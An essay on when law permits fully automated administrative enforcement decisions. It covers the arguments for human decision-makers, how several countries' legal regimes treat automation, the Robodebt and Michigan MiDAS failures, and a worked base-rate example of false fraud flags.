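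Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, a legislature could restrain harsh decisions by capping the penalties that software may impose. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, connect their ideal of role-reversibility with mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already objected that nobody can have a right to mercy because it is discretionary. This answers a demand for mercy, but a claimant could still ask that somebody be able to grant it.

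Role-reversibility, the ideal that decision-makers could change places with the people they judge, fits administrative enforcement awkwardly. A parking official probably drives and may get a ticket herself. A benefits investigator with a permanent salary may never need the benefit she polices, so she is much less likely to change places with a claimant. An authority that wanted to follow the ideal might put former claimants on its review panels, much as Bovens and Zouridis proposed panels of affected citizens.

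### Accountability

Public power differs from private power in that those who hold it must justify their use of it. The argument from accountability is:

- The public entrusts power to officials on the condition that they answer for how they use it.
- To answer for a decision, someone must be able to explain it and face consequences if it was wrong.
- Software cannot face consequences, and often nobody can explain its output.
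- Therefore, an official should make the decision.

In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) writes that English courts developed their control of government by directing orders at particular officials and bodies, not at the state as a whole. In *Doody*, the House of Lords required a Home Secretary who set a minimum prison term to show "how his mind is working". A machine-learning model has no reasons of this kind to disclose. Sales therefore suggests that if an authority cannot explain in evidence how its system works, the courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to make it again.

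One could reply that the authority as a whole can answer for its software, as the Council of Europe already requires. Adding an official at the end of the process may even make accountability worse, because she can be blamed for a system she could neither inspect nor change. The Chinese police officers in Shi's study were in roughly this position when courts ordered them to issue certificates that the national platform blocked them from printing.

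This reply does not dispute the first two premises but changes who is accountable. The public needs to know who chose the system, approved its rules and decided to keep using it, but it doesn't follow that one of these people must handle every parking ticket.

### Consistency, accuracy and records

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, and his co-authors have argued for comparing software with officials as they actually are, including their inconsistency, bias and delay. Sales sets out much of the same case:

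- Like cases deserve like decisions, free of whim.
- An official with thousands of cases cannot check her reasoning against every earlier decision.
- Well-designed software can apply one rule to everyone, quickly, and keep a record of what it did.
- Therefore, requiring an official in every case can make enforcement less fair as well as slower.

Replacing software with people can lead to worse results. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from the community, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to relying on people's choices, and they found far fewer. Huq also cites a study of domestic violence defendants which estimated that machine forecasts could cut reoffending among those released from 20% to 10%. Sales points to research in which doctors assessed heart scans more accurately with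 AI. The doctors still made the assessments, so that research supports helping people decide more than replacing them. None of these examples involves deciding whether someone deserves a penalty for something they have already done.

Another advantage of automation is that a program can log every input and step, whereas an official may not remember why she rejected a claim. But the log is useful only if someone can understand it. Sales notes that a supplier may keep a program's workings secret, most people cannot read code, and some models are too complex for any human to follow.

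Consistency is also worth much less when the rule is bad. Sales discusses *Johnson*, a British case about Universal Credit, a benefit that falls as the claimant's earnings rise. To suit automation, the regulations counted the wages that arrived within each monthly assessment period. Suppose a claimant's period starts on the first of the month, which is also her payday. If 1 June is a Sunday, her employer may pay her on Friday 30 May. She then receives two wages in May and none in June, so her benefit for May drops sharply although she has earned nothing extra.

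In *Johnson*, the government argued that it needed a simple calculation for many millions of claimants, but the Court of Appeal held that the arrangement was irrational. The software had applied the rule consistently, and a caseworker could hardly have helped, because the regulations fixed the calculation. The case is therefore good evidence that a rule should not be trusted just because it is easy to automate, but it gives little support for putting a person in every case.

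Software can treat two different cases alike because it does not have the information that distinguishes them, such as why each claimant missed a deadline. For decisions to be consistent, someone must first decide which differences matter and collect information about them.

### Huq's well-calibrated decision

Huq accepts that authorities often use machine learning badly, but thinks the remedy is to improve it. He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, which would address concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination.

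In statistics, a score is well calibrated if it matches how often the thing it predicts happens. If a system gives 1,000 claimants an 80% chance of having committed fraud, about 800 of them should have done so. An auditor needs many cases to check this, so the right Huq proposes could help with an error that a review of one file would probably miss, such as a system that overstates the risk for claimants with irregular hours. But calibration does not settle every question of fairness. Huq notes that designers cannot equalise all the usual measures of false positives across groups at once, and that returning to human decisions does not solve this.

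Calibration also leaves about 200 honest people among the 1,000. Huq illustrates the difficulty with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue. A friend who sees the blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if there had been one. A fraud score based only on a claimant's age, address and job resembles the owner's guess, because it would be the same whether or not the claimant had cheated.

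Huq does not object to using such evidence for predictions. He sees more of a problem when an authority uses it to establish a past act and assign responsibility, because a penalty that does not depend on what people did will not deter them. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest, so the individual has no ground to complain if it is lost. This seems too quick, because an honest claimant surely has an interest in being able to avoid punishment by staying honest.

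Huq limits his proposal to decisions that suit machines. He thinks machine learning is unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component and may be unsuitable for assigning blame. He and the defenders of human judgement therefore disagree mostly about whether machines should make predictions, such as which files an agency should investigate first, and much less about whether machines should decide if somebody is guilty.

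### What kind of human?

A law may require a human without specifying much about who that person should be. The GDPR uses the phrase "human intervention". Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its outputs, and override or stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a software output even when other information shows it is wrong. These tasks are demanding, but the phrase "natural persons" specifies only that the people doing them be human.

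The objection to the newer wording is that it assumes any human has the judgement that earlier administrative law was meant to create through training and office. Officials were trained in the rules they applied, held offices with defined powers and could be disciplined for abusing them. Weber's model was even designed to keep ordinary human feelings out of their decisions.

The objection is too strong if applied to the AI Act as a whole, because another provision requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a public authority can still satisfy much of the political language about "human-centric" technology without saying who will review decisions or how much time that person will have. Solove and Matsumi warn that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output.

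The arguments for a human decision-maker also call for different qualities in that person. Role-reversibility requires the least, only a human who could face the same process herself. To do individual justice in the funeral example, the official has to know the benefit rules well enough to see why the source of the money matters. Dignity requires that she have time and some skill at listening. For accountability, she needs an official position and the power to reverse the decision.

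### A parking offence and a suspected fraud

The case for automation is strong when a car has stood for two hours in a paid parking zone, photographs show its number plate and a visible sign, the database contains no payment, and the law sets a standard fine. Two drivers who did the same thing should pay the same amount, and an official who looked at the file would have no judgement to make.

The individual justice argument applies only to unusual cases, such as a driver who collapsed at the wheel and needs to reach an official with the power to cancel the fine. The dignity argument is weak, because the fine implies almost nothing about a driver's character, and drivers may be glad not to discuss it with anyone. Role-reversibility adds little because the stakes are low. Accountability requires the city to answer for its cameras, but not to assign an official to each photograph. Huq's proposal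 is useful here, since even a plate reader that is right 99.9% of the time would make about 1,000 errors in a million readings. An auditor could check whether dirty or foreign plates account for most of them.

Suppose a benefits agency compares a claimant's declarations with payroll records and finds €3,000 in wages that she did not report. Its software flags her for fraud. The software can compare the figures and calculate a possible overpayment more reliably than a tired official can. But fraud also requires intent to deceive, which the discrepancy does not establish. She may have reported the job by telephone to someone who never entered it, or misunderstood a form.

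Individual justice is now a strong argument for a human decision-maker, because the claimant's explanation could change the finding as well as the penalty. Dignity is another, since the agency would be calling her a cheat. Accountability requires an official who can explain the accusation and has the power to drop it. Role-reversibility gives some support to including a former claimant on the panel, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection makes it the least secure of the four arguments. Accusations like this one are obvious candidates for a reserve of humanity, the doctrine that humans must make certain public decisions.

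Consistency still matters, because one investigator may see confusion where another sees deceit. The agency could use software to show investigators how colleagues decided similar cases, and a well-calibrated score to choose which claimants to investigate first. But if it treated a score of 80% as proof, it would punish about 200 honest people in every 1,000 with that score. It could identify them only by looking at what each person had done.

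## Which enforcement decisions may be fully automated

Several legislatures allow a fully automated decision only where an official would have had no discretion to exercise. An official has little to judge when issuing a parking fine, for example, but a great deal when accusing someone of fraud. Elsewhere the law starts from the affected person's data rights or from the authority's ability to explain its software, so the same automated fine can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

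### The discretion test

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, adopted in 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion concerns which measure to take, while a margin of assessment concerns whether the rule's conditions are met. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a city rule under which health officials who find rotten fruit in a shop may close it, fine the owner or publicise the matter in the local newspaper. The officials have discretion because they can choose among these measures. They must also judge whether a bruised peach is "rotten", but this does not by itself give them a margin of assessment. German law recognises one only in particular cases, where the courts leave the final decision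 on such a term to the authority.

If a German statute charged every company €50 for filing a report more than 30 days late and let the authority issue the notices by software, Section 35a would permit full automation. If the statute instead allowed a charge of up to €50, an official would have to set the amount. Without a legal provision for automation, the authority could not introduce it merely because the calculation was easy.

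A special statute takes precedence over Section 35a, as Fu Chuangyu (2025) points out in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构*, an article on when the law should allow fully automated administration. The German parliament could therefore still authorise software to exercise discretion in a particular field.

A separate rule, section 155 of the Fiscal Code, lets German tax offices assess tax by software alone, using the return and the information they already hold, unless something in the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. The return must include a field where taxpayers can write anything they think an official should look at, and filling it in counts as such a reason. Suppose an employer reported a bonus that a taxpayer says she never received, and the bonus would leave her owing €1,200. An official has to deal with this if she explains it in the field, but if she leaves the field empty,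 the bill may go out without anyone having read her return.

South Korea's General Act on Public Administration, passed in 2021, is closer to section 35a. Article 20 lets authorities use fully automated systems, expressly including AI, to issue decisions if a statute provides for it and the decision involves no discretion. An authority could therefore automate a fixed surcharge on an unpaid bill, but not an order closing a restaurant for up to six months, because someone has to decide how long the closure lasts.

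A lawyer can usually apply the discretion test by reading the statute alone. This is convenient, but the test takes no account of how well the software works, so a learned model that misreads muddy number plates can pass it, as can a correct table of fees. Covilla reports that German scholars have also criticised section 35a as too broad, because it keeps software out of cases where it could help to analyse complicated facts. They add that administrative law already accepted some decisions that nobody makes, such as a permit that takes effect when the authority fails to reply.

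A legislature can also avoid the discretion test by removing officials' discretion. The Dutch rule that makes a car's owner pay regardless of who was driving did roughly this. The test protects any discretion that a statute already gives officials, but it doesn't give the legislature a reason to grant it.

### Data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR looks stricter because it starts from a ban on significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A fine or benefit cut will normally need authorisation by law, since it does not usually arise from a contract with the person.

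Article 22 provides the fewest specific guarantees when a decision is authorised by law. For decisions based on contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result. For decisions authorised by law, there must be suitable measures to protect the person's rights and interests, but the authorising law determines what they are. If a statute allows a welfare agency to stop payments automatically when a claimant misses an appointment, the statute must contain safeguards, but the wording of Article 22 does not itself entitle the claimant to speak to an official.

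In *Schufa*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly. It held that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a fraud score might fall under Article 22 even when an official signs the decision letter, depending on how real her involvement is. Covilla reads the judgment as accepting automated decisions that involve discretion if there are safeguards such as human intervention on request.

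On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a simplification package that Ferrari Zumbini expects to make targeted changes to the GDPR and the AI Act. The draft would reword Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of situations in which they are allowed. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Public enforcement would probably change little, because authorisation by law would stay on the list. The proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they may amend it first.

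The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 retains something close to the old ban for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other data, an organisation may make significant decisions by software alone if it tells the person about them, lets her make representations, provides human intervention on request and allows her to contest the result. A council could automate penalties for littering caught on camera under these conditions. Data protection law would no longer require a statute authorising the automation, although the council would still need the power to impose the penalty.

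### Explanation and human responsibility

In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council accepted a law that widened the use of algorithms as the sole basis for individual administrative decisions. It required the authority to control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it had dealt with the person's case. It concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

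A French agency could therefore let software calculate a late fee from a published scale, but it could not leave a decision to a fraud model that retrained itself every night on new cases. A machine-learning model that developers freeze before use is harder to classify. It no longer changes its rules, but the agency may still be unable to explain a particular result in detail. According to Ferrari Zumbini's account of French case law, the agency also cannot invoke a supplier's trade secret when an algorithm affects someone's rights.

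Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took a stricter position in 2019, in disputes over software that assigned teachers to schools. It held that an algorithm may not be the only basis of a decision, and that a person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. Italy's Law 132/2025 similarly allows authorities to use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible.

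Under this law, an Italian inspector could let AI draft a fine against a restaurant, but she would have to decide whether to impose it and be responsible for the result. Ferrari Zumbini notes that, under the same law, authorities should also use AI to speed up procedures and provide more services. This may conflict with the inspector's duty to decide, since the easiest way to issue more fines is to spend less time on each. The 2025 law covers only AI, so a simple program that looks up a fixed fine may fall outside it, although the court's principle applies regardless of the type of software.

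### The reserve of humanity

Some scholars want a more general rule. Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, argues for a "reserve of humanity", under which the law excludes AI from decisions for which it is unsuitable. He compares this with the Spanish rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers, because their protected status helps them resist political and private pressure. He thinks existing laws already contain the idea, including a 2010 Catalan law that limits automation to decisions a program can reach from objective criteria.

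Ponce Solé applies the reserve to discretion in formal decisions, which an authority makes through an administrative procedure. He thinks software may help officials but should not replace them unless a statute expressly allows it and the exception can be justified under the right to good administration. He would not fully automate even a bound decision if the law requires the authority to hear the person first, because a human has to consider what that person says. This would rule out full automation for some penalties that pass the German test.

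His main objection to software that follows written rules is its rigidity. English courts do not let authorities "fetter" a discretion by deciding in advance how they will treat every case. An authority may have a policy, but under *British Oxygen*, a case he cites, an official with discretion must not "shut his ears" to an application. British authorities must follow both this doctrine and the looser data rules of 2025. Spain's Supreme Court reached a comparable result in 2015, when it annulled a provision that had turned a discretionary review of medicine prices into an automatic calculation.

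His argument about learned models relies partly on empathy, which he defines as the ability to understand another person's difficulties and adapt one's conduct to them. He distinguishes it from pity and does not want officials to favour people they feel sorry for. His legal argument is that good administration requires an authority to consider every relevant factor, which can include poverty, disability or an honest mistake. He says software can imitate empathy but cannot put itself in the place of someone who falls ill, grows old or dies, because it does none of these things.

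An authority needs to find out that a claimant was ill and give the illness its proper weight, but Ponce Solé does not show that only someone capable of being ill can do that. His stronger argument comes from McCann, who argues that exercising discretion involves a moral commitment by the official. If a machine exercises the discretion, officials will be tempted to use it to avoid responsibility.

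His other objection is that machines lack abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for reasoning from a puzzling fact to an explanation that would make sense of it. Suppose a claimant who has answered every letter for six years suddenly ignores three. An official reasoning by deduction would apply the rule that unanswered letters lead to suspension. One reasoning by induction would estimate from past files that, say, 70% of such claimants have moved away. One reasoning by abduction, remembering that she had mentioned an operation, might guess that she is in hospital and telephone before stopping her money. In Ponce Solé's account, rule-based software deduces and statistical software induces, but neither can make this kind of conjecture from a general understanding of the world.

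He based his account on the technology of 2023 and accepted that it might change. This part is now out of date. Language models routinely suggest explanations for puzzling facts, and Fu reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, interpreted a vague term in a penalty law almost as well as a legal practitioner. Somebody would still have to check whether the woman was in hospital, but an official's guess would need the same check.

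Ponce Solé's opponents include the Spanish scholar Gamero, who sees no objection in principle to automating discretionary decisions if the designers can adapt the system to the circumstances. Spain's national statute on automated decisions does not mention discretion. Covilla takes this to mean that discretionary decisions may be automated, while Ponce Solé wants parliament to add a prohibition.

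Covilla defends automated discretion only for some decisions. Health officials choosing which of a city's many fruit shops to inspect go by previous violations, patterns or a hunch, or may simply remember walking past a shop. He argues that software trained on earlier inspections can make this choice alone because the choice does not affect the owner's rights. He would not let software impose sanctions, because they may affect those rights. He would also exclude policy choices and decisions that require causal reasoning about particular circumstances, and he wants people to resolve any challenge to an automated decision.

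Covilla and Ponce Solé therefore agree that software should not choose sanctions where the law leaves discretion. They may not disagree much about inspections either, because choosing a shop to visit is often not a formal decision covered by Ponce Solé's reserve. But Covilla is too quick to treat selection as harmless. An inspection takes up the shopkeeper's time, and if the software keeps sending inspectors to one street because they found violations there before, its shops will be fined more often than equally dirty shops elsewhere.

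### Stronger authority for more intrusive systems

China has no general rule on which decisions authorities may fully automate, and Article 41 of its penalty law, which deals with electronic monitoring, does not settle the question. Two Chinese scholars have proposed that the legal authority a system needs should depend on what it does to people. In *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, an article on the legitimacy of automated administration, Li Qing (2023) judges this by whether the system takes control of the decision away from the authority and whether it intrudes on people's rights in a new way.

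| What the system does | Example | What Li requires |
|---|---|---|
| Advises officials without a new intrusion | Software that suggests the amount of an environmental fine | The authority's own review |
| Assists officials and collects personal data | Traffic cameras | Legislation, including ministry or local government rules |
| Assists officials and reduces procedural rights | The traffic police app 12123 | A statute, a State Council regulation or a local regulation |
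| Replaces officials in granting a benefit | Shenzhen's instant approvals | The applicant's consent |
| Replaces officials and intrudes on rights | Singapore's electronic road charging | Fresh authority from the special legislation that created the power |

The app lets drivers view alleged violations and pay their fines. Li thinks consent cannot justify it, because few drivers who click "agree" when they register will have read and understood the terms. Drivers may then lose the chance to state their case, and may find out that they parked illegally when it is too late to avoid a penalty by moving the car. Li therefore considers a rule made by the police ministry insufficient.

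Fu thinks consent can be enough, but only where software applies fixed rules or carries out a judgement that an official has already made. The driver must agree to the automation of that particular decision, understand how it works and have a human procedure available instead. If neither consent nor legislation supports the automation, Fu would treat the decision as void. In one of Fu's examples, traffic police software linked to a national database of drug users automatically cancelled the driving licences of people listed in it. Fu considers this unacceptable, which is understandable given that Wang Li lost her licence because someone had used her identity.

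Under Fu's scheme, software that applies an authority's own scale of penalties needs a basis in legislation. Fu considers speeding suitable for such authorisation because the penalty depends on the speed and the road rather than on the driver's motives or income. Machine learning needs the strongest legal basis, a law that sets out the purpose, the types of decision, the procedure and the arrangements for human intervention. Fu expects minor financial penalties to qualify more easily than detention.

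Consent is an odd basis for a penalty, because the choice may hardly be free. Fu describes a driver in Chengdu who used a self-service machine because the queue at the counter was long, and later complained in court that the system had denied him his right to state his case. Requiring legislation avoids this problem, but it matters who provides the legal authority. Fu would let government departments authorise rule-based systems by interpreting existing law, which would often leave the decision with the bodies that want to use them.

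### Who decides when software issues the notice

Even where no statute forbids automation, a decision may be invalid because nobody with the power to make it made it. Miller, the ombudsman of the Australian state of New South Wales, explains in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* that when a parliament creates a power, it gives it to a person or a legal body such as a corporation. An official cannot delegate that power to software, because the law treats software as a thing.

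Officials can still get help under the *Carltona* principle, named after a 1943 British case, which allows staff to perform a minister's functions on her behalf. The principle might extend to some software, but Miller warns that it rests on administrative necessity, so efficiency alone is not enough. Anyone who holds a discretionary power must also remain open to exceptional cases. Miller concludes that Australian authorities in practice cannot fully automate discretionary decisions.

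The results can be strange, as the 2018 *Pintarich* judgment shows. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large amount of tax, plus interest. The office offered by letter to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by a certain date. He did, but the office later demanded more interest. A computer had generated the letter from information an officer entered into a template, without the officer seeing the finished text.

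A majority of the Federal Court held that the office had never decided to waive the interest. A decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and nobody had gone through the mental process. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change because technology now allows decisions to be made without human mental input.

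The ruling meant that the tax office was not bound by its own letter. The same reasoning could also work against an authority, since someone who receives a penalty notice from a computer might argue that nobody decided to penalise her. Miller cites the case to show that the law might not recognise a machine's output as a decision. That would protect people poorly, because they could not rely on a favourable letter without knowing what an official had been thinking.

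Under the law, Revenue NSW, the state agency that collects unpaid fines, "may" issue a garnishee order, which requires a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. The word "may" gives the agency a choice, but for some years its software selected debtors and sent orders to the banks without an official considering each case. People, some of them on low incomes, complained to the ombudsman after finding their accounts emptied.

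The barristers James Emmett and Myles Pulsford examined the system's legality for the ombudsman's investigation. They advised that the person who holds a discretionary power must exercise it personally, subject to the rules on delegation and on acting through others. By then, Revenue NSW had added an employee who approved orders in bulk. Miller cites the case when he warns that "merely placing a 'human-on-top' of a process" does not make it lawful. The system would presumably have been easier to defend if the statute had required the agency to seize the money in every case, but such a rule would have done little to help debtors.

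A parliament can settle by legislation whether automated decisions are valid. British tax tribunals had questioned notices and penalties that no identifiable officer had issued. The Finance Act 2020 then provided, with retrospective effect, that the tax authority may do by computer whatever one of its officers may do. Miller thinks legislation like this can change officials' role, so that those who used to decide cases become responsible for designing and maintaining the machine that deals with them.

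Australia's constitution may limit full automation. It allows people to seek court orders against an "officer of the Commonwealth", and Miller raises the possibility that this bars the federal government from adopting a system so autonomous that no such officer remains.

### Borderline cases

Fu finds disputed meanings even in traffic offences, which should be the easiest cases for the discretion test. In 2020, a court in Taizhou, China, held that a car had run a red light even though only part of it had crossed the stop line, because a car in that position already obstructs people who have a green light. The official had no discretion over whether this was an offence, but someone still had to work out the purpose of the signal before a camera could apply the answer to everyone.

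An authority can sometimes make a rule easier to automate by replacing a vague term with something a program can count. For example, Chinese law regulates safety in "other places" open for public activities, and the police of Zhejiang province decided that this includes a rented home with ten or more beds on leases of up to three months. But a program that checks only the number of beds will miss dangers in homes below the threshold, such as a blocked staircase in a home with nine beds.

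Fu also quotes provincial scales for cancelling the licences of drivers who exceed the limit by more than 50%. In Hunan, the police may cancel a licence if the driver reaches 180 km/h on a motorway. In Anhui, one motorway criterion is driving at double the limit or more, and another is exceeding the limit by at least half for a second time. A driver with no previous offence who drives at 190 km/h where the limit is 120 could lose her licence in Hunan but would meet neither of these Anhui criteria. A program could apply either scale without using discretion, because officials already exercised that discretion when they wrote the scale.

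Learned models can suggest a fine without using the penalty scale. Fu gave DeepSeek the facts of a real case in which a small company had left about 4,000 tonnes of coal in the open and then cleaned up promptly. The model suggested a fine of 65,000 yuan, while the environmental authority had imposed 48,000. Fu considers the results close, although the model's fine was about 35% higher. One comparison cannot show which amount was fairer.

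British tax law has a harder case for the discretion test. A person who files a return late owes no penalty if she had a "reasonable excuse" and filed without unreasonable delay once the excuse ended. Suppose one taxpayer spent the week of the deadline in hospital with her child, while another waited until the last evening and found his computer had broken. Most people would excuse her more readily than him, but no programmer could list every acceptable reason in advance.

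Legally, however, the tax authority has no choice. If the excuse is reasonable, the person owes no penalty, and a tribunal can decide for itself whether the authority was right. On a strict reading of section 35a, a rule like this would involve neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, so software could decide whether the mother's excuse was good enough if a legal provision permitted the automation. The test fails here because it relies on an official's freedom to choose between outcomes to identify cases that need judgement, and some cases need judgement even though only one outcome is lawful.

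The tax authority can avoid the difficulty by having software impose the penalty for lateness and officials consider excuses on appeal. This works for the mother if she knows that she can appeal and has the energy to do so. The free-text field in the German tax return involves officials earlier, because an explanation written there must reach an official before the bill goes out.

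## From a data match to a finding of breach

A tax authority can easily prove that a return was late, because it records the day the return arrives. It is much harder to prove that somebody concealed a job or moved abroad without telling anyone. Authorities often look for such breaches by data matching, which means comparing records from different sources, such as a claimant's declarations and payroll data, for discrepancies that may show one.

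A discrepancy shows only that two records disagree. Before calling it a breach, an official has to know that both records are correct, concern the same person and cover the same period. She also has to rule out lawful explanations, such as wages paid late for work done before the claim began. A finding of fraud also requires evidence of intent. Officials traditionally settled these points by reading the file, asking the claimant and writing to the employer. Australia, Michigan and the United Kingdom each ran a scheme that skipped or postponed some of this work, and each wrongly accused or cut off thousands of people.

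### Averaged income in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services devised it, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the report summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

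Software compared the income people had declared to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office typically held one figure for a whole year. The scheme therefore used income averaging, which spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. She then lost the job, claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and correctly declared that she was earning nothing. The software averages her wages over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. She therefore seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits.

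If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an average income of A$1,000 a fortnight would entitle her to A$450 less than the full rate. Over 13 fortnights, the calculated overpayment is A$5,850, and a 10% penalty raises the demand to A$6,435. The wage figure and the arithmetic are correct, but she owes nothing because the calculation wrongly assumes that she earned the same amount each fortnight.

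Averaging works for someone who earns the same wage all year, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students are especially exposed to averaging errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017, and in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* (ANU Reporter) he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

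Centrelink had used averaging before Robodebt, but its officers had also investigated. According to a passage from the Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, a business association, compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and used their legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, the agency could act on the tax office's figure without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. She received a gross income figure for a period that might not match the weeks she had worked. If she did not supply details to contradict it, she faced a debt and potentially the automatic penalty.

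The law did not allow this. In *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian law journal LSJ, a lawyer named Townsend explains that Centrelink had to be satisfied that the person had been overpaid in the particular fortnight. An annual figure divided by 26 cannot establish that. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that in November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. That same month, the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid in the *Amato* case, with the government's consent.

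Counts of the people affected vary. The 2020 class action settlement covered about 400,000, The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives more than 440,000, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000 victims. The government has since refunded or cancelled about A$1.76 billion that it wrongly claimed.

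The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three suicides. Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came into official use. She was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public, including how little interest anyone had taken in whether it was legal.

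In September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of the refunds and A$112 million from the 2020 settlement. The claimants had reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The new payment, which still needed court approval when the government announced it, would bring the total cost to about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the scheme was originally supposed to recover.

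Holding individuals responsible has been harder. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them but later reversed that decision. It published its report, *Operation Myrtleford*, in March 2026 after hearing 39 witnesses in private. According to *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an Independent Australia opinion piece that criticises the secrecy, the outcome all but exonerated Scott Morrison, the minister who had introduced the scheme, and Kathryn Campbell, the department's former head. Compensation has come from public funds, and it remains disputed whether the people who designed and approved the scheme have answered for it.

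### Fraud findings in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went further than Robodebt because it accused people of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using it in October 2013. When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. According to the claims that a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), a late or unsatisfactory reply led automatically to a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. The claimants also said that the software spread quarterly income evenly across the weeks, which is essentially what Robodebt did.

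People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, so some people learned of the accusation only when a refund did not arrive.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and reversed about 93% of them. In a 2018 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Robert Charette reported a fuller count of 40,195 such findings, of which 85% were wrong. He also reported a 44% error rate among 22,589 findings in which a person had taken some part. Involving a person seems to have helped, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and 44% is still far too high for findings of fraud.

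These figures measure how often the agency withdrew a finding of fraud. Some of the people whose findings were withdrawn may still have received too much money by mistake. But a mistake has very different consequences from fraud, and the software's only evidence of intent was a discrepancy and a claimant's silence or poor answer.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

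### How a good test produces mostly wrong flags

Both schemes used poor methods, but even a much better method can produce more wrong flags than right ones if the base rate (the share of people in the whole group who are actually in breach) is low.

Suppose an authority checks 1,000,000 records, 1% of which involve a breach. Its test catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other records.

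| | In breach | Not in breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flags are correct, or about 31%. The test wrongly flags just 2% of honest people, but there are 99 honest people for every one in breach, so the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. An official who hears that the test clears 98% of honest people might easily assume that 98% of flagged people are in breach.

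A larger share of the same test's flags would be right where breaches are more common. If 10% of the records involved a breach, the test would produce 90,000 correct flags and 18,000 wrong ones, so about 83% of its flags would be right. A method that works well on suspicious files may therefore perform badly when an authority extends it to everyone. To make 90% of the flags right at the original base rate of 1%, the authority would have to cut the share of honest people it flags from 2% to about 0.1%.

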